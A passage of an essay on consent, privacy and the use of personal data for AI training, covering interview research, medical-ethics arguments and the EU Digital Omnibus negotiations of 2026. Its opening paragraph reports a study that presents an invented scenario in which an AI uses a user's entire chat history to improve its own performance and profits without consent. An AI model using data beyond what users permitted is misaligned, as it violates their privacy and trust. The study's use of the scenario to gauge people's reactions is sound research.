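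Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people about invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly. In one, a user asks for a fuller answer based on their past chats. The AI gives it, then reveals that it has also been using the whole history to improve its own performance and profits. Six people thought this was bad, six thought it was good, and 15 had mixed feelings. By comparison, 20 of the 28 condemned an AI that seemed to cheat at a coin toss.

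The people who disapproved mainly pointed to the lack of consent and to not knowing how the AI was using the data. Those who approved said the AI was doing its job. Ten of the 15 with mixed feelings weighed the better performance, or the AI's openness about it, against consent and privacy. The other five thought the user should have known. Banks had designed the scenario as a betrayal, but nobody described it as disloyal.

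Banks interviewed few conservatives, and 28 interviews can't show how common any view is. The company is also easier to defend in the scenario than in the woman's case, because the user had chosen the service, was talking to the AI that learned from the chats, and could have stopped. The woman may never have used a chatbot, and she couldn't have been expected to know, before the technology existed, what companies would do with her post.

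### The trouble with asking

Even a company that wanted consent would struggle to get it. Brown and colleagues think that individuals cannot give informed consent to training, partly because researchers are still working out the risks. A forum member in 2012, for example, could have agreed to "any future use" of her words, but nobody could have told her that software might one day guess her home town from a remark about a road junction. The company could write to the forum's members now, but some of their email addresses may no longer work, and some members will have died.

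Consent is harder to apply when a text contains facts about other people. A woman can consent to the use of her own post, but if it also describes her husband, he might refuse. If everyone mentioned in a text had a veto, hardly anyone could publish a memoir or complain online about a landlord. We don't give people that veto over human writers, and instead rely on norms about what is fair to repeat. The same norms could apply to AI developers, but they concern what a model may reveal, which neither spouse's consent would settle.

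Consent forms also fail because people don't read them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Some 74% skipped the privacy policy. The terms allowed the network to share users' data with employers and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed these clauses. Skipping these policies is understandable. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website she visited would spend about 200 hours a year on it.

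The difficulty of asking for consent doesn't settle whether developers need it, though they sometimes conclude that it excuses them. The company needs the woman's consent only if she has a right to refuse the use of her post for training. If she has that right and the company can't ask her, it should leave the post out or find a justification strong enough to override her right. The difficulty does show that collecting a signature from each person is a poor way to protect anyone, even where consent matters.

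People could decide as a group instead of consenting individually. Members of an online forum might vote on which developers could use their posts and on what terms, and a committee could review the terms in detail for everyone. The group could allow a hospital to use the posts and refuse an insurer, which no member could achieve alone. But a vote binds the people who lost it, so it is closer to a law than to consent, and it needs some reason why they should accept the result.

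### A duty to contribute

Medical ethics offers a possible reason for people to let others learn from their data. *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), by the bioethicist Ruth Faden and colleagues, argues that patients have an obligation to contribute to improving health care. Patients whose doctors know that lupus can cause a rash benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients. Faden and colleagues reason that because patients benefit from such knowledge, they share a responsibility to add to it. Someone who accepts the benefits but refuses to let the hospital learn from her chart, when sharing it would pose no burden or risk to her, leaves others to do her share.

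The framework limits this duty. Patients need not join a trial of a new drug, which still requires their specific consent. They should normally accept that a hospital studies their records or compares how well two standard treatments work, provided it tells them. The patients' duty is one of seven. The others fall mostly on the people who run the system, who must respect patients' rights, avoid burdening them and reduce unfair inequalities in health.

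The argument applies best to a model for diagnosing lupus that a public hospital trains and uses. It has some force for general chatbots, since many people with lupus use them for free to understand their test results. But an AI company doesn't owe the woman the care and confidentiality that a hospital already owes its patients. And the people who contribute data don't always benefit from it, as with the insurer's model.

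Even if people have a duty to contribute their data to AI training, that doesn't entitle a company to take it. A rich man may have a duty to give to famine relief, but the charity may not take the money from his bank account without his permission. Governments can enforce some duties of this kind through taxes, after a public decision about who pays and what for. A company that took people's posts and then cited their duty to contribute would be enforcing a duty that benefits it, without any such decision.

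Finally, the duty concerns general knowledge. Doctors need the woman's symptoms but not her name, so the duty doesn't support retaining her name. It is most useful as an argument against someone who wants a developer to learn nothing from her post, and it gives her a reason to let the developer learn from it even if she has some right to refuse.

### The proposed European rule

European lawmakers are now deciding whether companies need people's consent to train on data about them. The GDPR already lets companies use personal data on several grounds besides consent, and private developers who collect text from the web often rely on one called *legitimate interest*. In July, the European Data Protection Board adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. The Board sets out three conditions for using this ground. The company must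 pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Lawyers call the last condition the *balancing test*. The Board suggests that developers avoid websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data and those that clearly oppose scraping.

Legal experts have disputed whether legitimate interest covers AI training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle this with a new Article 88c, part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. According to the organisation EAIF (2026), the proposal kept the balancing test and added a right to object that companies could not override. In April 2026 the member states rejected the article. The news agency Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use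 of personal data by AI* that they had gone further than the EU's data protection authorities, which supported the idea if it came with safeguards.

Six months later the member states changed their minds. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis, a new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. Companies relying on that ground would still have to pass its balancing test. Whatever ground a company used, it would have to take protective measures and respect the GDPR's existing right to object. Under that right, a person gives reasons arising from her own situation, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.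 This protects the woman less than an absolute right to object would.

Health data would get more protection. According to KIberblick, companies could not collect it on purpose, though training data could include it incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, make sure that it never appeared in the model's answers or reached anyone else. A developer that copied the whole web might argue that the woman's diagnosis was included incidentally, but one that deliberately copied a lupus forum could hardly do so.

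The GDPR also has an exception for health data that a person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that this requires a clear act showing that the person meant the general public to see the data. This test is close to Brown and colleagues' distinction, and it leaves open whether the exception covers someone who wrote under her own name for fellow patients.

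The privacy group noyb, which had helped Holmen with his complaint about ChatGPT, calls the Council's position "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It says the article would make the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including data people entered decades ago and data about people who were never an AI company's customers. noyb argues that the safeguards add nothing, because the GDPR already imposes them, and that American companies with huge stores of data would gain most. A month earlier, noyb's founder, Max Schrems, had warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). European teachers' unions also urged governments to reject the article, in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026).

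noyb and KIberblick thus disagree about how much the balancing test would still do. On the wording that KIberblick describes, a regulator could still find that a person's interests outweigh the company's. noyb's fear is that, once the law names AI as a legitimate interest, companies would nearly always win. That depends on how regulators and courts would apply the article, which nobody can yet know. "Expropriation" is less apt, since people don't own the facts about their lives.

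Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, attacks other parts of the package in a 78-page paper from October 2026. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), his publisher's summary, reports his view that the GDPR already strictly limits AI-based decisions. Korff objects above all to a Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, which he thinks would violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He welcomes its withdrawal but warns that attempts to revive it continue. The Council's position gives his warning some support. It leaves the definition unchanged but adds an article under which data with the names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot work out whom they describe. That test may be hard to pass, since AI agents can now identify many pseudonymous writers for a few dollars each.

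Supporters mostly make economic arguments. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said the Council's measures would cut compliance costs and help competitiveness and innovation. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the package, had recommended adopting Article 88c and an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in training. These are reasons to think training is worth the loss of privacy, and they belong in the balancing test. They don't show that training involves no loss of privacy, as the argument from human learning would if it succeeded.

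Governments disagreed as well. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that a special rule for AI would end the GDPR's equal treatment of all technologies. Under such a rule, a company might find it easier to justify putting someone's post into a training set than into an ordinary database. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted further changes, and the strongest pressure came from Germany, which proposed exempting some businesses, charities and individuals from the GDPR. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia ultimately voted against the Council's position. KIberblick reports that Germany mainly complained about weak protection for trade secrets.

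The article is not yet law. The European Parliament must agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission, and expects to do so in February 2027. Its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, told a consumer group's event that she could not imagine Europe becoming more competitive by hollowing out fundamental rights. Aura Salla, a conservative, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. She also wants Europe's data included in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least have to pay for it. Stroebele Romero reports that the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

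Some of the people who would have to apply the rule oppose it. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reported on 26 November that 64% of 114 senior compliance staff surveyed in Irish financial companies opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent, while 20% supported it because it would simplify their work. The present three conditions apply until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. A woman who thinks that a developer has struck the balance wrongly can complain to her national data protection authority, but she may not know that the developer used her post.
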